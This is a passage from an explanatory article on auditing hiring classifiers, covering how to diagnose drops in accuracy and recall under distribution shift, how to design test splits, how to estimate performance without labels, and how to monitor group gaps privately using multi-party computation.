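How much of the fall each cause explains also depends on which change is calculated first. If the auditor changes the error rates first, while the base rate is still 20%, accuracy falls from 84.8% to 80%, and the change in base rate then accounts for the remaining 18 points. Neither order is more correct, so it is safest to say that the base rate explains 17 or 18 points of the fall and the error rates explain 5 or 6.

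To explain a change in the gap, the auditor repeats the calculation for group A and subtracts one group's result from the other's. If group A's accuracy also fell by about 23 points, the gap would be about the same, and the developer would have an accuracy problem but no new fairness problem.

### What remains after reweighting

If the drop in recall is real, the next question is whether the qualified people in the test set differ from those in the validation set. Here are two ways in which recall could have fallen from 40% to 32%:

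| Qualified people recommended, group B | Validation | Test, if careers changed | Test, if careers stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional careers | 30 of 60 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Unconventional careers | 10 of 40 (25%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 250 (32%) | 80 of 250 (32%) |

In the middle column, Model 2 recognises each kind of applicant as well as before, but more of the qualified applicants are of the kind it recognises badly. In the last column, it recognises both kinds less well, so a change in the mix of careers can't be the reason.

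*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a general version of this check, which tests whether the features have changed among people with the same label. A pure base-rate shift leaves those features unchanged, so if they did change, the auditor can rule it out but can't yet tell whether the cause is a covariate shift or a concept shift. The test also needs enough people with each label, which is difficult when few applicants are qualified.

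A change in the standard for the label is easier to test for. Model 2's selection rate rose from 11% to 20%. The scores don't depend on the labels, so more generous ratings alone couldn't have caused the rise, and the applicants must have changed. The employer could also ask its current managers to rate some of the earlier employees again, without seeing the old ratings.

Comparing applicants one feature at a time is impractical when there are many features. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead trains a second classifier to predict from a person's features which dataset they came from. People whose dataset is hard to predict have features that are common in both. The auditor gives these people more weight in each dataset, so that the two weighted samples have similar features. Any difference in accuracy between these samples must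 come from a difference in how features relate to labels. The rest of the drop in accuracy from validation to test comes from the difference in features.

The researchers tested this method on census data, using a model that predicted who had a job. The model was trained in West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a difference between the states in how the features related to employment. The researchers had left education out of the features, and people in Maryland tend to have more education. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

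In two other experiments, a shift in the features lowered accuracy, but the best remedy differed. One model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and adding data from all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. The other was trained on data that covered all ages but included too many young people, and giving more weight to the older people raised its accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. Cai and colleagues built these shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find, but a developer with real applicants would still have to guess which feature was missing.

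An average can also hide a large fall in accuracy in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. For some patients, accuracy may have fallen by far more than 2 points. Their method first tests whether accuracy has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large group, defined by any combination of features. If it has, the method tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the fall. The user must choose the minimum group size and the largest tolerable fall beforehand.

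The first stage is useful for hiring because it can find groups that nobody thought to list, such as part-time workers with foreign degrees. The second stage needs more caution because it keeps every explanation that the data can't rule out. A small dataset can't rule out much, so an employer with few applicants may end up with a long list of possible explanations.

### Stating assumptions before calling a gap unfair

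The same reweighting can compare two groups within one dataset. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently for groups that differ in their features or base rates. They therefore advise auditors to state how they think the groups differ, and what causes what, before treating a gap as unfair. For a model that doesn't use group membership, each assumption makes a prediction that the auditor can check:

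| Assumption | When the gap should disappear |
|---|---|
| The groups have different features, but people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified | When comparing people with the same features |
| The groups have different base rates, but qualified people look alike in both groups, and so do unqualified people | When comparing people with the same label |
| People with the same features are not equally likely to be qualified in each group, and the second assumption is false too | In neither comparison, as a rule |

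A vendor can't defend Model 1 by making the second assumption, that group B simply has fewer qualified applicants. If that were true and Model 1 ignored group membership, recall would be the same in both groups, but it is 80% in one and 60% in the other.

The first assumption is harder to deal with. The classifier in the section on labels was worse at judging unconventional careers, which were more common in group B. Its recall was 82% in group A and 66% in group B. If the auditor reweights group A to have group B's mix of careers, group A's recall also becomes 66%. The difference in careers therefore accounts for the gap, but that doesn't make the gap acceptable. The classifier may be bad at judging unconventional careers only because its developer collected too few examples of them.

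Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under the first assumption, a terrible model that ignores group membership passes the check as easily as an excellent one. The check therefore can't distinguish a poor model from a real difference between groups. The auditor also has to find out whether a better model was possible, for example by collecting more data on unconventional careers and retraining.

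On census data, the method gave different results for different labels. Differences in features explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted high income, but generally not when it predicted public health insurance coverage. For insurance, adding each person's race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. So an auditor can't assume that an explanation for one label will hold for another, even when both labels come from the same survey.

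Their analysis mostly assumes that the labels are unbiased, that the data are representative, and that accurate prediction for every group is the right goal. In hiring, the labels are often biased and the data unrepresentative. If the dataset contains only people the employer hired, the auditor also has to make an assumption about how the employer chose them, as with inverse propensity weighting. The advice to write assumptions down in advance is still sound, mainly because they are then harder to adjust once the gap is known. But a 20-point recall gap is reason enough to start investigating without a complete causal theory, because applicants can't wait for one.

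### Designing the datasets to prevent surprises

If a developer splits the records at random, the validation and test sets resemble each other, so any change over time shows up only after launch. Splitting by date is more realistic. The developer might train on 2023 and 2024, validate on the first half of 2025 and test on the second half. It also helps to set aside a random sample of the validation period and leave it unused until the model is final. This sample comes from the same population as the validation set, so if the model performs worse on it, the cause is selection on the validation set or chance. If performance is lower on the later test set than on the sample, the cause is a shift in the data over time or chance.

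A vendor that will sell to new employers should also test on employers whose records it didn't use for training or validation, because results can differ a lot from one position to the next. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on the applicant's own group. However the developer splits the data, it should keep each person's applications in the same set, so that the classifier can't score well by memorising people.

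The average gap across employers also depends on how they are weighted. Suppose one employer has 9,000 applicants and no gap, and four others have 250 applicants each and a gap of 20 points. The average gap is 2 points if employers are weighted by applicants, and 16 points if they are weighted equally. He and colleagues recommend reporting both, because the applicant-weighted average can hide a problem at small employers.

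*Nested validation* helps when there is too little data for a large separate test set. The developer divides the records into, say, five parts, sets one aside, and uses the other four to train, compare and choose models. The developer then tests the chosen model once on the fifth part, repeats the process until each part has served as the test, and averages the five results. The developer never uses a part to choose the model tested on it, so selection doesn't inflate the average. But the work takes five times as long, and the result describes the developer's way of choosing models rather than the model that goes on sale.

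The developer should write down the metrics, groups, threshold and largest acceptable gap before seeing any test results. Otherwise they could pick whichever metrics and groups look best afterwards. For a model picked from many, *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) focuses on the lowest plausible performance. The equivalent for fairness is the largest plausible gap. If Model 1's 20-point recall gap, which has a standard error of 5.3 points, came from a test set, the largest plausible gap would be 20 + 1.64 × 5.3, or about 29 points.

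The size of the test set should depend on the number of qualified people in the smallest group. To measure a recall of about 60% to within 10 points either way, the developer needs about 92 qualified people from that group. That takes 460 applicants from the group if 20% are qualified, and 9,200 if 1% are.

Sample sizes shrink much faster when groups are defined by several characteristics at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) starts with 5,000 hospital patients, of whom 2,689 are women. Only 620 of these women are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. The paper uses a regression to estimate results for all the groups together, so the estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on data from other women, other older people and other Hispanic people. This was considerably more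 accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. However, it moves a small group's estimate towards those of related groups, so it may understate a problem that affects only that group.

Finally, the rule that the test set be used only once is easier to follow if someone else holds its labels. The developer hands over the finished classifier and gets back one set of results.

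### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Once the classifier is in use, the employer may wait a year or more for performance ratings. Some employers never share them. Galdón-Clavell found that companies didn't tell Barcelona's employment agency what happened to the candidates it sent them. The agency could therefore track its own shortlisting rates but couldn't detect discrimination by employers.

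Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, fill in the confusion table without labels. If the scores are calibrated, an applicant who scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being qualified and so counts as 0.8 of a qualified person. Suppose 100 people from group B apply and the threshold is 0.5:

| Score | Applicants | Expected qualified | Expected unqualified |
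|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (recommended) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 (rejected) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.1 (rejected) | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The classifier should have about 16 true positives and 12 + 5 = 17 false negatives, which gives an estimated recall of 16 / 33, or 48%. The estimated precision and accuracy are 80% and 79%.

They tested the method on eight public datasets, drawing 1,000 batches of 500 people from each population. These are the average errors for three of the datasets, in percentage points:

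| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, original population | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Income, shifted population | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Unemployment, original population | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Unemployment, shifted population | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring), original population | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| ASSISTments, shifted population | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 |

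On the shifted tutoring data, the method estimated accuracy at about 90%, but the actual accuracy was 59%. The scores were no longer calibrated on that data, and a user without labels would have had no warning.

The estimate for a single batch can also be further off than the average. For unemployment in the original population, the recall estimate for one batch could easily be 18 points too high or too low, because only about 17 people in 500 had a positive label. An employer with few qualified applicants would face the same problem, and the scores may also be less reliable in that case. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which deals with medical images, argues that methods of this kind struggle when one class is rare, and it corrects the scores separately for each class.

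To estimate gaps, the developer has to check calibration within each group. If group B's qualified applicants often get scores that are too low, the estimate counts them as mostly unqualified and misses the errors the auditor is looking for.

Other methods are designed for particular kinds of shift. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) adapts the calibration to the new mix of features, and it beat its competitors over more than 900 combinations of model and census data. For a base-rate shift, Asiaee and Aryan prove that one can calculate the new metrics from old labels and new unlabelled applicants, because recall and the false positive rate stay fixed.

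That assumption is slightly wrong for Model 2. With a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 4%, a selection rate of 20% implies a base rate of (0.20 − 0.04) / (0.40 − 0.04), or 44%, and an accuracy of 71%. The true base rate was 50%, and the true accuracy was 62%. From the estimate, the employer would have seen more than half of the fall in accuracy months before any ratings came in, but could not have detected a drop in recall, because the calculation assumes recall hasn't changed.

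All these methods fail under a pure concept shift. When the employer in the last section lowered its standard for good performance, Model 1's recall in group B fell, but the applicants' features and scores did not change, so an estimate based on them could not change either. Label-free estimates also inherit any bias in the labels that the developer used for calibration.

A few new labels would help a great deal. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones to estimate accuracy and AUC, including for subgroups. The random interviews suggested in the section on labels would supply some new labels and give the employer some chance of noticing a concept shift.

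### Monitoring when nobody may see the group data

Comparing groups also requires knowing each applicant's group, which is a legal problem in Europe. As He and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act calls for monitoring hiring systems after release, but its special permission to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias covers only development. After release, the employer would need the applicants' consent, but regulators doubt that people who want a job give consent freely.

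The system that He and colleagues built with InfoJobs avoids this with *multi-party computation*, in which two organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose an applicant tells the independent third party that they belong to group B, coded as 2. The third party's software draws a random number, say 731. It sends 2 + 731 = 733 to the employer, keeps −731, and deletes the original answer. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group. A joint encrypted calculation adds the two numbers, combines the result with the employer's record of whom it recommended, and reveals only the totals for each group. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part.

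InfoJobs ran the calculation on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024 in about 46 minutes. This was a test of the engineering, in which InfoJobs itself acted as the third party and used only age and gender, which it already held. The privacy guarantee also depends on the two organisations following the protocol and never pooling their numbers.

Encryption doesn't improve the labels. InfoJobs can't assess millions of candidates by hand, so He and colleagues expect platforms to use automatic matching scores to decide who counts as qualified. If those scores come from the system under review, recall will mostly measure how closely the system's decisions match its own scores.

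Voluntary answers can also distort the gap. Applicants are asked only after they learn their result, which makes consent freer but may discourage rejected applicants from answering. Suppose Model 1 recommends 60 of group B's 100 qualified applicants. If half of those 60 answer the question but only a quarter of the other 40 do, the system counts 30 recommended and 10 rejected, and reports a recall of 75% instead of 60%. He and colleagues suggest statistical corrections for missing answers, but these depend on an assumption about who doesn't answer, which the employer can't check because the system hides who answered.
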